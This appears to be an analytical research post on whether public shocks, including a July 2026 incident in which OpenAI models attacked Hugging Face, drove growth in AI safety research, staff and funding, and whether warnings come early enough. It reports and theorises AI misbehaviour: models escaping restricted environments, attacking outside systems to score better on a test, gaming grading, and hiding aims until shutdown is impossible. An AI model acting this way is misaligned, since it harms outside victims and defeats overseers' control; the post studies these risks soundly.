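Polls can pick up a change of mood within weeks, but it takes years of data to show whether that change brought researchers or money into AI safety. Safety papers at leading conferences, estimated staff numbers, and grants from the field's largest charitable funder have all risen steeply since ChatGPT's release. The incident of July 2026 came too late to explain the growth in papers and staff, and it probably explains little of the growth in grants. ChatGPT is a much more likely cause, but it was a new technology as well as a public event, and could have led to much of what followed even if nobody had been alarmed.

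### Papers

Researchers used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety, meaning work on misaligned or highly capable systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model put 2,328 papers in the safety class.

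| Conference year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers | Submission deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | October 2021 to May 2022 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | September 2022 to May 2023 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | September 2023 to May 2024 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | October 2024 to May 2025 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | September 2025 to January 2026 |

The conferences grew from 4,998 accepted papers in 2022 to 11,979 in 2026 even without NeurIPS, but that accounts for little of the increase in safety papers. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2022 level, there would have been about 115 safety papers in 2026.

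The biggest proportional jump came in 2024, when the share nearly tripled. An effect of the 2023 shocks should appear at about that time, because papers reach conferences after a long delay. Submissions for ICLR 2023 closed two months before ChatGPT came out, and those for NeurIPS 2023 closed two weeks before the extinction statement. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had time to respond to both. The July 2026 incident cannot have caused any of this growth, because authors had submitted every paper in the table by the end of January. If the incident drew people into research, their papers will begin to appear in 2027.

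However, capable language models also became widely available to study in 2023. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, so a university group could examine a good model directly instead of through a company's interface. Researchers with no fear of AI could find plenty of publishable problems in such models. The largest topics among the safety papers are interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (657 papers), and alignment training (457). Alignment training has obvious commercial uses, because companies use it to get chatbots to follow instructions.

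Topics more closely related to catastrophe still have few papers. The model found 55 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 34 on scheming and deception, and 9 on controlling models that may be misaligned. This favours availability over alarm as the explanation, but only weakly, because much of the work on those topics appears in preprints, reports and blog posts, which the count excludes.

Alarm may also have changed how researchers describe their work. Someone who had studied adversarial robustness (how well a model withstands inputs designed to fool it) for years might have started mentioning AI safety in abstracts once the subject became respectable. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts would then count more safety papers even though the research had not changed.

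Extending the trend from before ChatGPT gives an estimate of how many of these papers would have appeared anyway, but the estimate depends on the year the trend starts. The share grew from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.0% in 2022. At that rate it would have reached about 3.9% by 2026, or some 470 papers. If the trend starts in 2020, when the share was already 0.7%, the estimate for 2026 is only about 210 papers. The estimates differ so much because the model found just nine safety papers in 2019. If growth would otherwise have continued smoothly, something added between 500 and 800 papers to the 2026 total. This arithmetic can't show whether the cause was fear, better models to study or something else.

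### Staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 FTEs worked on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author had put the total at 400 in 2022 (300 technical and 100 non-technical). The field seems to have nearly tripled in the three years after ChatGPT.

These estimates cannot show a jump in any particular year, because the author gave each organisation its 2025 size in every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 technical safety staff in the data for both 2025 and 2010, the year it was founded. A reader objected that the resulting figure for 2015 was too high, and the author agreed that this assumption was the reason. If every existing organisation had doubled its staff in the six months after ChatGPT, the graph would not show it. The fitted growth rates,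 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, therefore measure only the growth from new organisations, weighted by their 2025 size.

The near-tripling is also doubtful, because the later count covers more organisations. The organisations in its tables that existed by the end of 2022 total 680 FTEs at their 2025 sizes, compared with the 400 that the author estimated at the time. Starting from 680, the field grew by about 60% in three years rather than 175%. Actual growth was probably between these rates, since 680 is too high for 2022 if the older organisations have since expanded, and 400 is too low if the first count missed some. The gap is largest for non-technical FTEs, with 294 in the later tables and 100 in the original estimate.

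Founding dates do vary from year to year, so they are more useful for detecting a shock.

| Year founded | Technical organisations | Non-technical organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |
| 2025 (part of the year) | 5 | 2 |

Of the 69 technical organisations listed, 39 were founded in 2022 or earlier, as were 25 of the 45 non-technical ones. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it can't have prompted many of the organisations founded that year. The boom in technical organisations therefore began before the first shock, and fewer were founded in 2023, the year of the loudest warnings, than in 2022. Policy and advocacy groups fit the shock explanation better, since the number founded rose in both of the following years.

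The numbers are small, though, and the dates are rough. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, is listed as founded in 2023 but began earlier as a team inside another organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000 but is listed among the non-technical organisations as new in 2024. Groups that closed soon after opening may be missing.

The effect of the 2023 shocks is clearest in government. The British AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the European AI Office account for almost a third of the FTEs at organisations dated 2023 or later (135 of 438). But the European office would probably have existed in some form without ChatGPT, since the law it enforces was already in progress.

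The author's 2022 model, which predates the shocks, provides another rough check. It predicted 484 technical FTEs in 2025, and the new count found 604. The extra 120 could reflect everything unexpected that happened after the forecast, including most of the effect of ChatGPT, which came out too late in 2022 to have influenced the prediction much. The British institute's 50 technical staff would account for over two fifths of the gap. But part of the gap must come from the new count including organisations that the old one left out. The gap is also a poor measure of the shocks' full effect because the field suffered a financial disaster in the same month that ChatGPT came out.

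### Grants in 2022 and 2023

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, nineteen days before the release of ChatGPT. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. His Future Fund had granted AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August, making it the field's second-largest charitable funder that year after Open Philanthropy, which gave roughly $73 million.

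Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, distributes money mainly for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its chief executive's review of the year, Berger (2023), *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reports that its grants for reducing long-term risks grew significantly in 2022. ChatGPT played no part in this growth. However, Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value that year, largely because the stock of Facebook's parent company, Meta, fell.

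When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety and other long-term risks. It lifted the pause around the turn of the year but adopted a stricter standard for grants. To set that standard, staff ranked nearly all the grants of the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made, and worked out how many the budget could cover, starting from the top. Karnofsky (2023), in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, estimated that only about 55% of the money Open Philanthropy granted in those 18 months would have met the new standard.

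Heads of government discussed extinction from AI in 2023, but *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that catastrophic-risk grants by Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, had not "increased much yet" and that the year's expansion was more about hiring. Those grants had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the staff responsible for them had only doubled, so Open Philanthropy did not have enough people to pursue the opportunities that AI's new prominence created. Smaller funders were short of money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* reports that in September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individual researchers, expected to fall short by $450,000 a month.

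The release of ChatGPT, which drew more attention to the field than any earlier event, therefore brought no immediate surge in charitable funding. It may still have had an effect, since without it the loss of FTX could have led to a steep fall. Annual totals show only the combined result of the two events, which pushed funding in opposite directions.

Berger does attribute the decision that followed partly to the burst of attention. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years. One reason was that AI's new prominence had made governments more willing to act, while few other donors had arrived. Another was the collapse of FTX. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and losing it cut expected funding by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit of funding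 a field grows with the logarithm of the total, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total and doubles if the total halves.

### From $168 million to $1 billion

The increase came later. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026. These figures cover technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training new people). They are not directly comparable with the earlier amounts because each count includes different things.

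| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $73 million | AI safety grants, by an outside count of the funder's database |
| 2024 | About $50 million | Technical safety research projects only |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

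The 2022 and 2024 figures don't justify a conclusion about how funding changed after ChatGPT. Funding appears to have fallen by a third if the 2022 figure is compared with the smaller figure for 2024, but to have more than doubled if it is compared with the larger one.

The $50 million figure comes from Berger (2025), *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, which calls that rate of spending too slow. Berger blamed the difficulty of hiring senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Peter Favaloro, who took over the technical grants in late 2024, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held them back. He added that colleagues who looked for missed opportunities found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Grants thus took at least two years to respond, and money was not the main obstacle for most of that time.

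Coefficient Giving offers two main reasons for the increase in 2026. The first is that powerful AI may come sooner than many experts had expected. The head of its AI safety grants cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, AI companies' unprecedented revenue growth, and personal experience of using the models daily. These are gradual developments that a specialist can follow without headlines, rather than salience shocks, which suggests that professional funders respond to different evidence from the public.

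The second reason is that funders expect other donors to bring much more money soon. Under the logarithmic assumption, this favours giving now, because if money will be plentiful in two years, a dollar does more good while it is still scarce. Organisations also need time to hire and plan before they can spend large sums well, so early grants prepare them for later ones.

### August 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to this work in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, so a chart of monthly grants would show a spike when we would expect a shock to cause one.

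Good evidence suggests that most of this money would have come anyway. In March, four months before the disclosure, Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, announced plans to "significantly scale" funding that year and prepare for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028. Coefficient Giving's staff worked in the spring on approving grants faster. Even without August, the 2026 total would be at least about $650 million, nearly double the previous year's, although some of that also came after the incident.

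Coefficient Giving's other programmes were growing too. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, the funder announced this gift for global health on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, which is not a plausible cause of it. Grants for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million by the autumn of 2026. They grew fivefold in two years, against roughly sixfold for AI safety, although no pandemic or biological attack had shocked donors in that time. Biosecurity is an imperfect comparison, because fear that AI will help people make biological weapons may have increased funding for both. Still, a funder that expands several programmes at once is probably responding mostly to its own wealth and plans.

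The incident may have contributed to a few grants. Coefficient Giving can now act quickly enough to respond to such an event. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety only 12 days after the first conversation. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit whose chief scientist had helped investigate the July attack. But Redwood was already a favoured grantee before the attack. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, it had received $36 million in November 2025, so it was well funded and known to the people who would have to approve a larger sum.

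Large single grants also make monthly totals erratic. The largest of 2026 was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. If Coefficient Giving approved it in August, it made up nearly half that month's total. Irving was previously chief scientist of the British AI Security Institute, so ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023 may have contributed to this grant indirectly, through an institute where people gained experience they could use elsewhere.

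### Growth without another shock

Most of the expected new donors own shares in AI companies. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, its employees have pledged shares to charity that the company matches, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate of $156 billion for the first two commitments together. The founders' promise was worth another $112 billion at the IPO price, but it is not legally binding.

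Only some of this will go to AI safety, and perhaps very little of the Public Benefit Fund will. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends to keep doing its safety research inside the company and to use the fund for other kinds of giving, perhaps including help for workers affected by AI. The fund's shares also can't pay for lobbying. Employees can choose their own causes, and charities working on poverty and animal welfare hope to attract their donations, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

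A small share of the donations from new AI fortunes could still transform the field. Berger told Smith that these donations might reach around $40 billion a year, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares and the donors gave away a tenth of their assets annually. About $1 billion of that would match everything Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Berger said he had almost no idea how much would pass through Coefficient Giving.

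Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. So far, the new wealth can have affected AI safety budgets mainly because funders expect it, as Coefficient Giving did. Money may also grow faster than funders can spend it, since Coefficient Giving still describes staff time as its main constraint.

This source of growth needs no further shock, but it does need AI companies to stay valuable. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' share prices. In Anthropic's first days on the stock market, its share price fell from about $95 on Thursday to $87.64 the following Monday, which Canelakes calculates cut the estimate of $156 billion by $12 billion. The field went through something similar in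 2022, when Meta's shares fell and FTX collapsed.

If AI companies' share prices fall because AI has stalled, the field may need less money for a while. If they fall because interest rates rise or competitors charge less, the danger will stay the same while the money to address it shrinks. A serious accident could persuade more people to fund AI safety, but it could also frighten investors and so make some of the field's richest donors poorer. Researchers funded by AI fortunes may also hesitate to recommend measures that would reduce those fortunes, although a funder can limit this problem by committing money several years in advance.

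Universities are a steadier source. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a visible connection to an organisation or funder dedicated to AI safety, compared with only 150 of the 954 from 2026 whose full text was available. The search missed about a tenth of these connections, which is too few to change the conclusion that most of the growth in papers came from researchers outside the original community. Their salaries don't depend on Coefficient Giving or on concern about extinction, and they will probably keep studying language models for as long as journals, students and employers are interested in them. Their work may be less useful for preventing a catastrophe, and nobody has measured how much of it helps.

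Companies may matter more than either, though their spending is hard to see from outside. One 2023 estimate multiplied the likely number of safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company by their cost, and got about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave Anthropic 40 technical safety staff, which one reader found surprisingly low. In November 2026, Anthropic began moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, equal to about a sixth of all the technical safety staff that the analysis counted worldwide in 2025.

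Companies' safety budgets can grow without public alarm because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. Spending would grow fastest on the kinds of safety that customers notice. A model that behaves well in every test but would resist being shut down might still sell well, so commercial demand gives companies much less reason to study that danger.

### What a sound test would need

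To estimate how much growth a shock caused, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without it. Annual totals are too coarse because the collapse of FTX, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the extinction statement all fall within seven months. Monthly or weekly records would be much better, provided they begin well before the event and the definition of safety work stays the same.

The date of each decision matters more than the date of its announcement. For grants, the useful date is when the funder and applicant first talked. If most of the applicants funded in August 2026 had approached Coefficient Giving before 21 July, the incident could have changed the size of their grants or sped them up, but it could not have inspired their projects. The funder's files would show when each applicant first made contact.

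Estimating a shock's effect also requires a comparison group. Coefficient Giving's global health and animal welfare programmes share donors and management with its AI safety work but have little to do with rogue AI. If AI safety grants rose more than grants from those programmes after the disclosure, and had not already been growing faster, the difference would be a fair estimate of the shock's effect. The same method could help show whether safety papers increased because researchers were alarmed or because language models gave them more opportunities for research. A researcher could measure the share of language model papers that concerned safety. If that share stayed flat from 2022 to 2024, safety papers multiplied because language model papers did so at conferences.

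Growth in resources can also help cause shocks. Berger counts the extinction statement among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees, because Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety. That funding helped produce the shock, which may then have attracted more resources. A study that treated the statement as unrelated to earlier funding would credit it with growth that was already under way. An accident such as the July attack is less prone to this problem, since no funder planned it.

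Interest in safety research has to be measured separately from the capacity to train researchers. MATS, which trains safety researchers, had 460 applicants for its summer 2023 programme and accepted about 60. If a shock had doubled the applications, the number of researchers trained that year would have been the same. Applications would rise within weeks of a shock, but places would increase only once somebody funded them and found mentors, and papers would follow perhaps a year after that. The July incident is recent enough that its effects could be tracked through all these stages, if MATS and similar programmes publish their weekly application numbers for 2026 and ask each applicant when they first thought of applying.

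## Will a convincing warning come early enough?

New staff, laws and research results all arrive some time after the shock that prompted them. A warning is therefore useful only if a convincing event happens early enough for people to notice it, agree on what it means, decide what to do, hire whoever will do it, and produce results before the danger becomes irreversible.

The danger may become irreversible well before any catastrophe. If an AI system had spread to computers that nobody could find, people might carry on as usual for months after losing the ability to stop it. Even a convincing warning during those months would come too late.

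### How long a response takes

Suppose a government responds to an AI accident by creating a team to work out how to control more capable systems. The durations below are illustrative, but plausible given the experience of 2022 to 2026.

| Step | Months | Comparable experience |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | OpenAI's fuller account of the July 2026 incident came five weeks after its first disclosure |
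| Agree | 2 | OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules seven weeks after the disclosure |
| Decide | 3 | Britain announced its taskforce three and a half months after ChatGPT's release |
| Hire | 9 | The British taskforce spent four months building its first team and needed far longer to get regular access to models |
| Produce results | 12 | New researchers may need about a year to publish |
| Total | 27 | |

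Hiring and producing results take 21 of the 27 months. If everyone noticed, agreed and decided twice as fast, the team would finish only three months sooner. If the team already existed, it would finish nine months sooner. The strength of the warning therefore matters less for research than one might expect, because most of the delay comes after people have decided to act.

Other responses depend less on hiring than on how quickly people can agree and decide. A company can pause training without hiring anyone, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run four weeks after disclosing the July incident. California's governor signed SB 53 into law 34 months after ChatGPT's release, and nearly all of that time was spent on reaching agreement and making decisions.

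The sum is only a rough guide. Steps can overlap, since a foundation can recruit while a legislature debates. A response that was already under way before the event will also make the lag look shorter than it is. And after 27 months the government has only its team's first results, which may not be enough to control anything.

### The case for doubt

The smoke-filled room is the best-known part of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, but Yudkowsky also argues from the history of technology. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. An expert who can't see how to build something feels much the same whether it is two years away or fifty. Outsiders have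 even less chance of seeing a breakthrough coming, because its timing depends on what the best-informed researchers know, and most people in a field know less.

A panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. Forecasts in a survey of 352 researchers also looked like guesswork. One group's combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group, asked about every task instead of every occupation, gave 44 years. The first group had already estimated dates for several specific jobs, which may have pushed its last answer later, but a 77-year gap between answers to such similar questions is hard to reconcile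 with any real model of progress.

If experts cannot say what would show that AGI is close, they will disagree about each sign as it appears. When the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, so that somebody can always argue the latest achievement was easier than it looked. In all his historical cases, experts were too pessimistic, and a list of technologies that arrived late would be at least as long, but he needs only the weaker claim that experts often can't tell how close a technology is.

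*Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (Soares, 2022) argues that even an undeniable warning might achieve little. In early 2021, Soares had advised effective altruists to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. The obvious target was gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more infectious or more deadly to study them. Few scientists do this work, governments pay for much of it, and no large industry depends on it. Yet by Soares's account, campaigners for restrictions had achieved "approximately nothing". If governments would not restrict such research even after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, Soares saw little hope that they would restrict AI, which has enormous commercial interests behind it and poses a much more abstract danger.

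Soares considered the reply that sympathetic advisers will be more senior by the time AI becomes dangerous. That may be true, but anyone who relies on it has to explain why governments would listen to those advisers in 2041 when they did not in 2021.

Another argument, which has circulated on AI safety forums for years, is that a system can serve as a warning only if it is capable enough to frighten people but not capable enough to succeed. If that range is narrow, AI might pass through it in a few months, and perhaps no system would try anything during that time. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related point that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the harm may not grow in step with the danger.

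A capable system might also hide its aims. If it understood that people would shut it down for misbehaving, it could behave well until they could no longer stop it. Ordinary training could make this worse, because developers train away the misbehaviour they see, and the failures that remain are the ones they missed. Warnings would then become rarer as models became more dangerous, so a year without warnings would be weak evidence that models were safe.

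### The case for hope

Grace (2021) replied that Yudkowsky was wrong about fire alarms as well as about AI. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed where they were while a fire alarm rang. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop were in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals. Grace isn't sure how well the evidence supports that explanation. But if alarms so often fail to make people leave, people who do escape fires must usually have some other reason to go, and the lack of an alarm for AI matters less.

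Grace argues that embarrassment slows people down but doesn't paralyse them. Evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early, and each of them makes it easier for the next. A summary of the essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, lists climate change, the ozone hole and nuclear weapons as dangers that people came to take seriously without a single moment when worrying became acceptable. If AI follows the same pattern, many people will already have noticed the danger and agreed about it before a shock, so the remaining lag will be shorter. However, gradual concern can be too slow, and Grace admits that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge".

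Another researcher answered the claim about a narrow range of capability differently, expecting that long before any AI could take over a country, AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. This researcher saw only a 10–20% chance that a failed takeover would be the sole frightening event. The two sides then found that they had mostly been disagreeing about whether a warning had to change the minds of half of all sceptics or only a tenth. The person who had proposed the narrow range accepted that a series of minor failures could be as persuasive as one large failure, and was more likely.

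*Preparing for a warning shot* gives a reason to expect such failures. Early arguments assumed a sudden jump from harmless AI to unstoppable AI, but capabilities have turned out to be uneven. A model may be excellent at breaking into computers but poor at avoiding detection. Hidden aims are still a worry, including for the researcher who expected many failures, who feared that developers would eliminate the obvious failures and leave only those in which a model waits to act.

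Readers of Soares's essay objected that COVID-19 is a single case. Governments acted after the attacks of September 2001, and they fixed the Y2K bug, a fault in how computers stored dates, and paid to track asteroids without waiting for a disaster. One British reader concluded from the pandemic that policy was easy to influence and that too few people were trying. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. This may be right, but it changes the question from whether governments respond to warnings, which history can help settle, to whether their best response would be good enough, which depends mostly on how hard AI is to control.

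According to an argument made in 2026, self-interest is enough to make leaders act without a disaster. Politicians can usually wait for an accident before acting, because it will probably kill other people. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them, and if they understood this, they would treat AI as they treat the threat of war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. But leaders must first believe in the danger, and convincing them is the purpose of a warning. Fear for their own safety also led the nuclear powers to build more bombs.

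### What would persuade a sceptic?

The best evidence on this comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. In April and May 2023 they brought together 22 people, who read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks. Eleven were sceptics, including nine "superforecasters" with records of unusually accurate predictions. The other eleven were AI researchers and analysts who worried about AI. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

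The participants also estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and what they would think of the risk if each one happened.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it, according to sceptics | Sceptics' estimate of the risk afterwards | Worried group's estimate of the risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 20% | 0.12% | 20% |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 5% | 0.20% | 30% |
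| AI causes a disaster with over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage | 3% | 0.25% | 32% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% |
| The typical superforecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 28% |
| AI causes two disasters within three years, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 17% |

The sceptics' estimate for a single escalating disaster was 0.25%, though people on AI safety forums sometimes quote it as their estimate for two. Their estimate for two was 1.3% when participants spent about an hour on the question and 0.32% when they spent about ten minutes. The worried group's corresponding estimates were 17% and 37%. Each group had only eleven people, so none of these numbers is precise.

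Two disasters, the second of which might kill 100,000 people, would move the sceptics only slightly more than a test result that harmed nobody. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that the sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a real demonstration of the abilities those arguments predict. A convincing warning could therefore come from a laboratory instead of a catastrophe, if somebody runs the right test and people believe the result.

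The sceptics would also become ten times more worried if other superforecasters did. They expected to learn more from this than from any other question in the study that would be settled by 2030. This fits the smoke experiment, in which people judged the danger by looking at each other. The researchers favour another explanation, that a change of mind among careful forecasters would show that surprising new evidence had come to light. Either way, if everyone waits for their peers to move, agreement will come late and may then come suddenly.

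Even a tenfold increase would leave the sceptics at 1%, far below the worried group. The gap may not matter for policy. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should bring the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. A warning might therefore lead people to support precautions even if they still think catastrophe is very unlikely.

The study also recorded the effect of a real shock. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the response from policymakers and the public. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public mood had changed. The shock had made these people more hopeful. If they were too hopeful, their sense of urgency could have weakened just as the public's was growing.

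People are not always good judges of what would change their minds, and superforecasters may not react as ministers would. But at least one of the events in the table has since happened. In November 2026 mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI, as described in the first row. The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and expected to learn almost nothing about the risk from it. The event in the second row may also have happened. Booth reports that OpenAI revealed in July that it had shut down an internal AI deployment after realising that the system had got out of its restricted environment. Whether this counts depends on what "disabling" a system means. The researchers could now ask the same eleven sceptics whether they have changed their minds as much as they predicted.

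### Warnings that stay private

An event can't warn the public if nobody outside the company hears about it. The public learned of the July incident partly because it had an outside victim. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, before it knew who, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role five days later. If the models had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the company could have kept quiet for much longer.

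California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report "critical safety incidents", but normally only serious harm, or the risk of it, counts. Booth puts the threshold at over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in property damage, and reports that OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose what happened. The law is a little less clear than that, because an analysis by the California Assembly uses similar figures to define a catastrophic risk, which is only one part of the definition of an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds cases in which someone is killed or physically injured because a developer loses control of a model or somebody steals or tampers with its weights, so one injured person could be enough. SB 53 also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get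 round controls, even if nobody is hurt.

LawAI, a think tank on AI law, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report in California or New York, or under a similar law in Illinois. In practice, OpenAI could choose whether to report it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version New York's legislature passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it before the governor signed. Bores had good reason to be angry with the industry, which had just spent millions of dollars to keep him out of Congress, but a company that had lobbied for a high reporting threshold would have benefited from it in July.

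A report to the state is not a public warning either. In California it goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the text of the law published by Counsel Stack requires that reports be protected from unauthorised access. Officials might act on a report, but it could not make the danger common knowledge. Employees can sometimes provide the missing warning. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's SB 53 differs from the New York law in protecting whistleblowers.

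Legislators have paid a good deal of attention to deadlines. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the proposed federal FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of incident it covers require no harm. Replacing the 15-day deadline would save 12 days from a response that might take 27 months. Dropping the requirement of harm is much more important because it could determine whether anyone responds at all, since the most useful warnings come before anybody is hurt.

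### How the predictions fared in 2026

The claim that few systems can frighten people without succeeding looks much weaker since July, when OpenAI's models attacked a real company, alarmed a great many people and did little lasting damage. A defender could answer that the models were only trying to do better on a test, and that most policymakers still don't want to stop AI development. That answer saves the claim by setting a high bar for what counts as a warning, since passing a reporting law or pausing a training run doesn't require a majority in favour of stopping AI.

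*Will there be warning shots?* predicted in 2025 that AI systems trying a little harder to escape would not be news. The prediction was nearly right about the incidents that companies disclosed or patched before July, but wrong about what happened in July, apparently because there was an outside victim.

Yudkowsky's predictions have a mixed record. He was right that the signs would stay open to dispute. People who agreed that the July incident was a warning still disagreed about whether it concerned loss of control or ordinary cybersecurity, and experts still disagree by a decade or more about when AI will surpass people. He also predicted that there would never be a time before the end when people could act without fear of looking foolish. But that fear is no longer much of an obstacle, since by the autumn the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for slower development, and about three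 quarters of Americans told pollsters they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Grace's picture of concern that builds step by step fits better, because the share of Americans who wanted politicians to prioritise AI rose in every poll from December 2025 to October 2026.

Soares has so far been mostly right about national governments. Congress had passed none of the main AI bills by early December. President Trump's fear of losing to China outweighed any personal fear of AI, which also counts against the argument from self-interest. But a reader suggested in 2022 that a warning might make the leading companies slow down even if policy didn't change, and that this could give researchers more time. OpenAI's pauses were steps of this kind, though they were short. Another reader reported that a prediction market gave only a 7% chance that a prominent event would make mainstream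 AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That now looks much too low, although companies' actions are imperfect evidence of their researchers' views.

The worry about hidden aims remains untested. The July models left traces that their victim noticed within days, so some capable systems are still bad at hiding, but others may be better at it.

### Three years or fourteen?

Whether the lags are short enough depends on how much time is left. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, good test results would be poor evidence of safety.

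Suppose the danger becomes irreversible in November 2029, at the end of Christiano's three years. A government that takes 27 months to get results from a new research team would need a convincing warning by August 2027. If the July 2026 incident was convincing enough and the government began at once, the team would report in October 2028, about a year before the deadline. A law begun at the same time that took as long as SB 53 would pass in May 2029, six months before the deadline, and companies would still need time to comply. November 2029 is the latest deadline that fits Christiano's warning, because a takeover within three years could also happen within one year.

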